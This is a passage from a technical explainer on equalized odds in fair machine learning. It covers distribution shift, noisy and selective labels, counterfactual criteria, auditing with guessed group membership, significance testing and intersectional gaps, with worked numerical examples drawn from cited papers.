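The group has dropped out, so conditional invariance holds in Q as well, and any predictor based on Z still has equal error rates.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove a similar result for any fixed rule, however it was developed. Each group's true and false positive rates stay the same after the shift, so a rule that satisfied equalized odds still does, and one that violated it keeps the same gaps between groups.

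Demographic parity is less robust. If a group's base rate changes by Δ, its acceptance rate changes by Δ × (TPR − FPR). A rule that satisfied demographic parity before the change still satisfies it afterwards only if

Δ₀ × (TPR₀ − FPR₀) = Δ₁ × (TPR₁ − FPR₁).

If the disease spreads in only one group, this requires the decision to carry no information about the disease in that group.

In simulations by Asiaee and Aryan, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 however much the base rates changed, while the demographic-parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. They propose restoring demographic parity by estimating the new base rates from people whose outcomes are still unknown and then setting a new threshold for each group. In one simulation, this reduced the demographic-parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 but raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

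*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* reports a similar experiment with trained representations. The models were trained on data with equal base rates and then tested on data with increasingly unequal ones. With marginal invariance, the demographic-parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, while the demographic-parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32. Both experiments kept the features fixed given group and outcome, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how often real populations change this way.

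Some changes in how the features look can break the guarantee. If the laboratory that serves group 1 switches to a cheaper test kit that gives false positives for 20% of healthy people instead of 10%, the false positive rates become 10% in group 0 and 20% in group 1, even though the base rates haven't changed. If both groups' laboratories switched, both rates would rise equally and equalized odds would still hold. It would also still hold after a change that the encoder ignores. For example, if savers in group 1 moved from credit unions to banks, a lender who looks only at whether people have savings would see no difference.

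A developer needs the true outcomes of recent cases to check for such changes, and a lender may wait years to learn who repaid. The guarantee also holds only for a fixed predictor, so it does not apply if the hospital updates the predictor to match each group's new base rate.

### Different cases within one outcome

A yes-or-no outcome can hide differences that matter. Suppose 60% of the diseased people in group 0 have a severe form, compared with 30% in group 1. In both groups, a test detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. Its true positive rate is 81% in group 0 and 70.5% in group 1, so it violates equalized odds even though it works equally well for patients with the same severity.

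Conditional invariance removes this gap by hiding severity. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* warns that an encoder may give patients with different severities the same representation, depending on their group. For example, it could assign the code "high" to every severe case in both groups, and also to three sevenths of the mild cases in group 1 but none in group 0. The code would then cover 60% of diseased people in both groups, but everyone with the code in group 0 would have severe disease, compared with only half in group 1. A doctor who used the code to decide who needs intensive care would choose many mild cases from group 1.

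A blind encoder can't do this unless other features reveal the group. An encoder that sees only severity has to discard it, and the doctor can then no longer tell severe cases from mild ones. In this example, I think discarding severity is more worrying than the gap in true positive rates. It is better to record severity and compare error rates among people with the same severity, where this test has no gap.

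### What equal error rates cost at best

The experiments measure how much usefulness predictors lose under particular methods, and a better method might lose less. In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) studies the best trade-off between usefulness and equalized odds that any predictor could achieve. Xu measures usefulness by I(Ŷ; Y), the information that the prediction carries about the outcome, and the violation of equalized odds by I(Ŷ; A | Y), the information that the prediction carries about group membership among people with the same outcome.

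If a lender tosses a coin to choose between two predictors and records the result, the violation and the information about the outcome are each the average of the two predictors' values. The best achievable information is therefore a concave function of the allowed violation. As the lender lowers the allowed violation in equal steps, each step loses at least as much information as the one before, including the last step to exact equality.

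Xu also shows that when the features already satisfy X ⊥ A | Y and every outcome occurs in every group, using the group can make predictions more informative only by violating equalized odds. If a predictor uses the group and satisfies equalized odds, it can be made blind by entering group 0 for everyone, whatever their real group. Among people with the same outcome, the features have the same distribution in both groups, so everyone's predictions now have the distribution that group 0's predictions had before. Because of equalized odds, group 1's predictions also had that distribution, so the blind predictor is just as informative as the original.

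Even when ignoring the group makes predictions worse, it may not change the decisions. In the medical test example, a doctor who treats everyone whose risk is above 50% would treat the same people with or without knowing their group.

On the Adult data, Xu found that every predictor that was more informative than the best one without the sensitive attribute violated equalized odds. Xu also trained models with a penalty calculated directly from the counts of predictions, groups and outcomes, which avoids the need for an adversary. On five datasets, this method was competitive with established methods and often better at low levels of violation.

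### Changing the data instead

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, change the data so that the best predictor is fair. They call a distribution ideal if the predictor that minimizes error satisfies a chosen fairness criterion exactly, however the different errors are weighted.

For a single feature that is normally distributed within each combination of group and outcome, they work out exactly when the data are ideal for equal opportunity. Three things must be the same in both groups:

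- the base rate;
- the distance between the average feature values of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0, measured in standard deviations;
- the ratio of the standard deviations for the two outcomes.

On such data, the best predictor also satisfies equalized odds and demographic parity. If the data are not ideal, Sharma and colleagues search for the closest ideal distribution, changing either every subgroup or only the disadvantaged group. They report that this improved fairness on synthetic and real data without reducing usefulness, and sometimes increased usefulness too. In one application, they adjust a language model's internal representations so that it predicts people's occupations from short biographies with less bias.

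These ideal distributions are designed for predictors that use the group, and they may not help a blind one. Suppose half of each group repays, and a credit score has a standard deviation of 10 in every subgroup. In group 0, the average score is 60 for repayers and 50 for non-repayers. In group 1, the averages are 50 and 40. These data are ideal because a lender who uses a cut-off of 55 for group 0 and 45 for group 1 has a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 31% in both groups. But a blind lender who uses a cut-off of 55 for everyone has a true positive rate of 69% in group 0 and 31% in group 1. To help the blind lender, the developer would have to shift one group's scores by 10 points, and shifting a new applicant's score requires knowing their group.

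Requiring equal base rates is also a serious limitation, and class-conditional independence does not require them. If the groups' true repayment rates differ, a predictor that is fair on the altered data may still have unequal error rates among the actual applicants.

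## When the true outcome or the group is not properly recorded

Class-conditional independence guarantees equal error rates across groups among people with the same true outcome. An auditor checking those rates has only the recorded outcome, and sometimes no record of anyone's group. Mistakes or omissions in either record can create an apparent gap or hide a real one.

### Errors in the recorded outcome

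The earlier medical test detects 80% of diseased people and flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups. In group 1, 300 of 1,000 people have the disease. Suppose doctors wrongly record a quarter of these 300 as healthy, whatever their test result. Of these 75 people, 60 tested positive. The records now list 775 healthy people, of whom 70 + 60 = 130 tested positive, so the measured false positive rate is 0.168. If group 0's records are correct, its measured rate is still 0.1, and the audit wrongly concludes that the test violates equalized odds.

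The measured true positive rate stays at 0.8, because the diseased people left in the records are a random sample of all diseased people. If p is the base rate and e is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the records list as Y = 0, then

measured FPR = w × TPR + (1 − w) × FPR, where w = pe/(1 − p + pe).

Since w depends on the base rate, the same rate of recording errors in both groups also produces a false gap. Group 0 has a base rate of 60%. If doctors misrecord a quarter of its diseased people as healthy too, its measured false positive rate rises to 0.291.

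Errors can hide a real gap if they depend on the test result. Suppose doctors investigate every positive result, but find a missed case only if the patient comes back. Group 1 has poor access to care, and most of its missed cases never come to light:

| Group 1 | Positive test | Negative test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased, recorded as diseased | 160 | 40 |
| Diseased, recorded as healthy | 0 | 100 |
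| Healthy | 80 | 620 |

In group 1, the measured true positive rate is 160/200 = 0.8 and the measured false positive rate is 80/800 = 0.1, the same as in group 0. But the test detects only 160 of the 300 diseased people in group 1, a rate of 0.53, and its actual false positive rate is 0.114.

Training a model to have equal recorded rates can also do harm. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example in which one group's labels are correct and a quarter of the other group's are wrong. Without a constraint, the most accurate blind rule on the recorded data makes no mistakes in the correctly labeled group and accepts two thirds of people with Y = 1 in the other group. Requiring equal recorded true positive rates makes the correctly labeled group's true and false positive rates both 50%, no better than a coin toss, and leaves the other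 group's real error rates unchanged.

Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for the real rates from the recorded ones. It assumes that, once we know the recorded outcome, knowing the true outcome wouldn't help predict the decision. A medical test breaks this assumption because its result depends on whether the patient has the disease, not on what was recorded. For the group with 75 misrecorded patients, the formula would give a true positive rate of 0.64 instead of 0.8.

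### Arrests and offences

The COMPAS dispute used arrests as the outcome, although courts are concerned with offences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor.

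They ask what the error rates would be if some white defendants had reoffended without an arrest. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that there are no false arrests and that arrests capture all reoffending by Black defendants. If hidden reoffenders make up 12% of white defendants, both races reoffend at the same rate. Applying their bounds to ProPublica's counts gives these figures:

| Defendants | False positive rate | True positive rate |
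| --- | --- | --- |
| White, measured by arrests | 23% | 52% |
| White, if all hidden reoffenders had lower-risk scores | 29% | 40% |
| White, if all hidden reoffenders had higher-risk scores | 5% | 63% |
| Black, measured by arrests | 45% | 72% |

Both gaps remain in either extreme case. The gap in true positive rates would shrink only if COMPAS gave higher-risk scores more often to white reoffenders who were not arrested than to those who were, which Fogliato and colleagues consider unlikely. So under these assumptions, different arrest rates alone can't explain the unequal error rates.

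We cannot tell from arrest data how many people reoffended without being arrested again. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about diagnoses, where nobody can tell biased labels from real differences between groups using observational data alone. It suggests consulting experts in the field, checking a subset of the records closely or running a dedicated experiment.

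### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same difficulty with bail, where we learn whether a defendant would miss a court date only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

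An auditor who looks only at accepted applicants will find a true positive rate of 100% in every group, because everyone in the data has Ŷ = 1. The measured gap between groups is therefore always zero, whatever the real gap is, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out.

Data from an earlier lender are more informative but can still mislead. Suppose 80% of repayers in group 0 have high credit scores, compared with 50% in group 1. The earlier lender accepted everyone in group 0, but in group 1 it accepted all the high scorers and only a quarter of the low scorers. Of every 100 repayers in group 1, the data contain 50 with high scores and 12.5 with low ones, so 80% of the group's recorded repayers have high scores. A rule that accepts only high scorers appears to have equal true positive rates in these data, but among new applicants the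 rates are 80% and 50%. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) makes the general point that adjusting a predictor on such data achieves equalized odds among the people the earlier policy selected, not among those who will face the new one.

The lender could instead use a model to predict which rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants in group 1 would repay, and the lender accepts 180 of them and 70 others. The group's true positive rate is 180/300 = 60%. If the model predicts that 45 of the 750 rejected applicants would have repaid, when the real number is 120, the measured rate is 180/225 = 80%. The predicted repayment rate among rejected applicants is 10 percentage points too low (6% instead of 16%), and this is enough to make group 1 appear equal to a group whose real true positive rate is 20 points higher.

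Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the model's error on rejected applicants from accepted ones, giving more weight to those who resemble applicants the lender usually rejects. This requires the lender to accept at least a few applicants of every type, so their training method encourages such exploration. In partly simulated environments, the method was about as fair and performed about as well as one with access to every true outcome. A real lender would lose money on some of the loans made for exploration.

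### Counterfactual equalized odds

Some decisions change the outcome. If a school gives a struggling student a tutor and the student passes, the records show a pass, even though the student needed the help. A predictor trained on those records may predict that similar students will pass without a tutor.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, proposed judging predictors by the outcome a person would have had under a fixed decision. Write Y⁰ for the outcome without the intervention, such as whether a student would fail without a tutor or a defendant would reoffend if released. Counterfactual equalized odds requires

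Ŷ ⊥ A | Y⁰.

For a loan, the fixed decision would be to grant it, so the relevant outcome is whether the applicant would repay if approved. Counterfactual equalized odds involves a hypothetical change in the decision, rather than in race or sex as in counterfactual fairness. The proof for blind predictors carries over, so a predictor that uses only X satisfies counterfactual equalized odds if X ⊥ A | Y⁰.

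*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) shows how much the two versions of equalized odds can differ. In its example, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. Among these students, 60% of the minority and 40% of the majority already have a tutor. In both groups, a predictor flags 80% of the students who fail and 10% of those who pass, so it satisfies ordinary equalized odds.

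Suppose three quarters of the students who would otherwise fail will pass if they have a tutor. Among 1,000 minority students, 400 need a tutor, 240 have one and 180 of those pass. The predictor flags 80% of the 220 who fail and 10% of the 180 who pass, a total of 194, or 48.5% of those who need a tutor. The same calculation for the majority gives 59%. If the school assigned tutors only to flagged students, the share of minority students in need who had a tutor would fall from 60% to 48.5%. The predictor does worse for the minority because more minority students had tutors when the school collected the data.

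Nobody observes Y⁰ for students who had tutors, so Mishler and colleagues estimate it. From the students without tutors, they model the chance of failure, μ, for each combination of features, group and prediction. The counterfactual true positive rate in a group is then

(sum of μ over the group's flagged students) / (sum of μ over all the group's students).

They correct this estimate using the model's observed errors and each student's chance of having a tutor. They also derive confidence intervals for the gaps and adapt Hardt and colleagues' post-processing to this criterion.

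The estimates require every type of student to have some chance of going without a tutor. They also require that, among students with the same recorded information, having a tutor is unrelated to whether they would fail without one. This second assumption is hard to defend if teachers choose students partly on what they see in class, or if judges respond to things in court that are not recorded. If either assumption fails, an auditor with categorical data may still be able to bound the rate with the algorithm in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*.

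### When a constraint corrects biased data

Fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy, but Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that equal opportunity can improve it when the training data are biased against one group. They assume that the best rule accepts the same share of each group and makes random errors at the same rate in each, so the base rates are equal. The rule may use group membership or infer it from the features.

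Suppose there are 3,000 people in group 0 and 1,000 in group 1, and the best rule accepts half of each group and is wrong about 20% of people. Group 0's labels are correct, but the records list half of the people with Y = 1 in group 1 as Y = 0:

| Group 1 | Best rule accepts | Best rule rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True outcomes (Y = 1, Y = 0) | 400, 100 | 100, 400 |
| Recorded outcomes (Y = 1, Y = 0) | 200, 300 | 50, 450 |

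A developer who minimizes recorded errors will reject everyone in group 1, because this makes 250 recorded errors in the group and the best rule makes 350, although the real errors are 500 and 200, respectively. Equal opportunity prevents this. If the true positive rate is zero in group 1, it must also be zero in group 0, and rejecting everyone in both groups raises the total number of recorded errors from 950 to 1,750. The best rule satisfies the constraint because its recorded true positive rate is 80% in both groups.

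The theorem also allows people to be missing from the data. Let r be group 1's share of the population and η the best rule's error rate. Let b₁ and b₀ be the shares of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0 in group 1 who stay in the data, and v the share of the remaining people with Y = 1 whom the records list as Y = 0. With unlimited data, training under equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)b₁(1 − 2v) − ηb₀] > 0 and

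(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)b₀ − ηb₁(1 − 2v)] > 0.

These conditions ensure that the best rule has fewer recorded errors than rejecting or accepting everyone. If group 1 is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the conditions hold for any amount of these kinds of bias, as long as some people with each outcome stay in the data and some positive labels remain.

Equalized odds works when the only problem with the records is that some people are missing, but not when labels are wrong. In the table, the best rule has a recorded false positive rate of 300/750 = 40% in group 1 and 20% in group 0, so a developer who enforced equalized odds on the records would reject it.

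The direction of the label errors also matters. If the records contain errors in both directions, enforcing equal opportunity on them can make predictions worse. Suppose two groups are identical, half of each has Y = 1, and the records reverse 30% of one group's labels. A blind rule has the same real rates in both groups, but its recorded true positive rate in the mislabelled group is 0.7 × TPR + 0.3 × FPR. This equals TPR only if TPR = FPR, so the only blind rules that satisfy the constraint are no better than chance. Wang and colleagues reversed 30% of women's labels in the Adult data. Training for equal recorded true positive rates then raised the false positive rate from 47% to 84% for men and from 53% to 78% for women.

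Equal opportunity therefore remedies a particular kind of bias, and a developer has to know that the data have it. If the groups' true base rates differ, or if mislabelling depends on the features, the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Auditing without group data

An organisation whose predictor ignores group membership may never have collected that information, and privacy rules can also keep it out of the data. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, mention a public competition to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Dozens of radiologists labelled the images, but the data did not include patients' age, sex or race, so nobody could compare error rates between those groups.

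Bharti and colleagues assume that the auditor has a model that predicts each person's group from the features, and that the auditor knows how often the model makes each kind of mistake. Its developer needs data on features and groups but not on outcomes. The auditor can then measure error rates across the predicted groups, but equal rates across those groups don't guarantee equal rates across the real ones.

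Suppose an audit covers 10,000 people, with 2,500 in each combination of guessed group and outcome. The predictor accepts 2,000 of the 2,500 people with Y = 1 in each guessed group, so the measured true positive rates are both 80%. The model that guesses the group is 98% accurate, and it assigns 100 people from each real group to the other. In the worst case, all 200 have Y = 1, and the predictor accepts all the misassigned people from group 1 and rejects all those from group 0. Moving them to their real groups gives true positive rates of 2,100/2,500 = 84% in group 1 and 1,900/2,500 = 76% in group 0. Real errors may be less extreme, but they are often related to the decision. For example, a model that guesses race from address misassigns people who live in neighbourhoods that are unusual for their race, and a lender may also use address to decide who gets a loan.

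In general, let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of all people who have Y = 1 and a guessed group of 1 or 0, and let t₁ and t₀ be the measured true positive rates. Let u₀ be the share of all people whom the model wrongly puts in group 0, and u₁ the share it wrongly puts in group 1. If the misassigned people all have Y = 1, the real shares are s₁ = r₁ + u₀ − u₁ and s₀ = r₀ − u₀ + u₁. The real gap in true positive rates then lies between

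B − u₁(1/s₁ + 1/s₀) and B + u₀(1/s₁ + 1/s₀), where B = r₁t₁/s₁ − r₀t₀/s₀.

The worst possible violation is the larger of the two endpoints in absolute value. The same formula with Y = 0 bounds the gap in false positive rates. The two worst cases can't generally occur together, because each assumes that all the misassigned people have the same outcome. Within each outcome, the theorem requires each guessed group to include at least as many accepted people, and at least as many rejected people, as the model wrongly put in that group. An auditor can check this condition, but it may fail for small groups.

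If the group model makes more mistakes in one direction, equalizing the rates across guessed groups doesn't minimize the worst case, meaning the largest possible gap between the real groups. Suppose the 200 misassigned people all really belong to group 0. With measured rates of 80% in both guessed groups, the real gap could be as large as 12.9 points. Lowering the rate in guessed group 1 to 75.6% reduces the worst case to 8.1 points. But if the predictor treats the misassigned people like everyone else, the real rates were already equal and the change creates a gap. Bharti and colleagues' method chooses the most accurate post-processed predictor that minimizes the worst case, so it limits how large the real gap could be but may not reduce the gap itself.

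In synthetic experiments with a group model that was wrong 4% of the time, this method and ordinary post-processing on guessed groups gave almost the same bounds when the mistakes were balanced. When all the mistakes went in one direction, ordinary post-processing made the worst-case gap in false positive rates larger than it was before correction.

Another experiment used chest X-rays from a dataset of 65,240 patients, with a model that guessed sex from the image and was wrong 2.3% of the time. Before correction, the only guarantee was that men's and women's true positive rates differed by no more than about 10 percentage points. The correction lowered this limit to 6 points with a small loss of accuracy. The real gap was smaller after ordinary post-processing, but an auditor without data on sex couldn't have known that.

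The guessed groups would be a safer guide if the guess were unrelated to the decision among people with the same real group and outcome. Bharti and colleagues note that the real gap is then proportional to the measured one, but testing this assumption requires the missing data. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with demographic parity. Corrections that treat an estimated group as the real one generally fail to make the real groups' predictions match.

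### Testing equalized odds from a sample

Even perfect records show only a sample of the people a predictor will affect. In the mortgage data, the model's true positive rate was 70% among both 2,000 experienced repayers and 200 young ones. The standard error of the difference between two measured rates is

√[t₀(1 − t₀)/n₀ + t₁(1 − t₁)/n₁],

where t₀ and t₁ are the rates and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of people. Here it is 3.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from −6.7 to 6.7 points. For the false positive rates, with 4,000 and 1,800 people, the interval is only ±2.5 points.

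Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 young repayers. Even with unlimited data on experienced workers, the interval for the gap in true positive rates would only shrink to ±6.4 points. If the real gap were 5 points, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect it only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 720 young repayers. Since only a tenth of young applicants repay, the bank would need data on about 7,200 young applicants. An audit that finds no significant gap may therefore have too little data, and its confidence interval is more informative than the test result alone.

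This calculation compares two rates. For continuous predictions or outcomes with many values, Romano, Bates and Candès, in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, developed a test that compares the data with artificial copies that satisfy equalized odds. It works like this:

1. Split the test data in two, and use one half to train a model that guesses the prediction Ŷ from the group A and the outcome Y.
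2. Measure the model's average error on the other half.
3. Give each person in that half a random group, drawn according to how common each group is among people with the same outcome. In the mortgage data, a repayer would be young with probability 9% and a non-repayer with probability 31%.
4. Measure the model's error again with the random groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say K times.

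The random groups depend on the outcome but not on the prediction, so the artificial data satisfy equalized odds. If the real groups help the model guess the prediction, its error will be unusually low with them. The p-value is (1 + m)/(K + 1), where m is the number of artificial copies with an error no larger than the real one. (Drawing groups without regard to the outcome would test demographic parity instead.)

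The p-value is valid for any fixed predictor if the people in the test data are independent draws from the same population and the auditor draws the random groups with the right probabilities. In practice, the auditor has to estimate those probabilities. In a simulation where 90% of people belonged to one group, an ordinary linear model had a typical error of 1.79 for that group and 5.48 for the other, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001. Training with a penalty for violating equalized odds raised the p-value to 0.476. This higher value gives no evidence of a violation, but it doesn't prove that equalized odds holds, because this test too is less able to detect violations when a group is small.

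### Gaps where groups intersect

A predictor can have equal error rates for men and women, and for young and older people, but not for the four combinations of sex and age. Suppose there are 100 repayers in each combination and a lender accepts these numbers:

| Repayers accepted | Young | Older | Both ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70% |
| Men | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 70% |
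| Both sexes | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Separate audits by sex and by age find no gap in true positive rates, but older women and young men who would repay a loan are much less likely to get one. The false positive rates can follow the same pattern.

Class-conditional independence has the same limitation. Even if the features are independent of sex and independent of age given the outcome, they may still depend on the combination of the two. A blind predictor is guaranteed equal error rates across the combinations only if the features are independent of sex and age jointly, given the outcome.

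Checking every combination leaves some groups with very few people. If only 20 of the 200 young repayers in the mortgage data belonged to a particular ethnic group, the interval for their true positive rate alone would be about ±20 points. More combinations also mean more false alarms. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, and comparing 39 of them with the remaining one on both error rates takes 78 tests. At the 5% level, about four of those tests would show a gap even if none existed. An auditor can reduce false alarms by dividing the 5% threshold by 78, but that makes each interval about 1.7 times as wide, so larger gaps in the smallest groups would go undetected.
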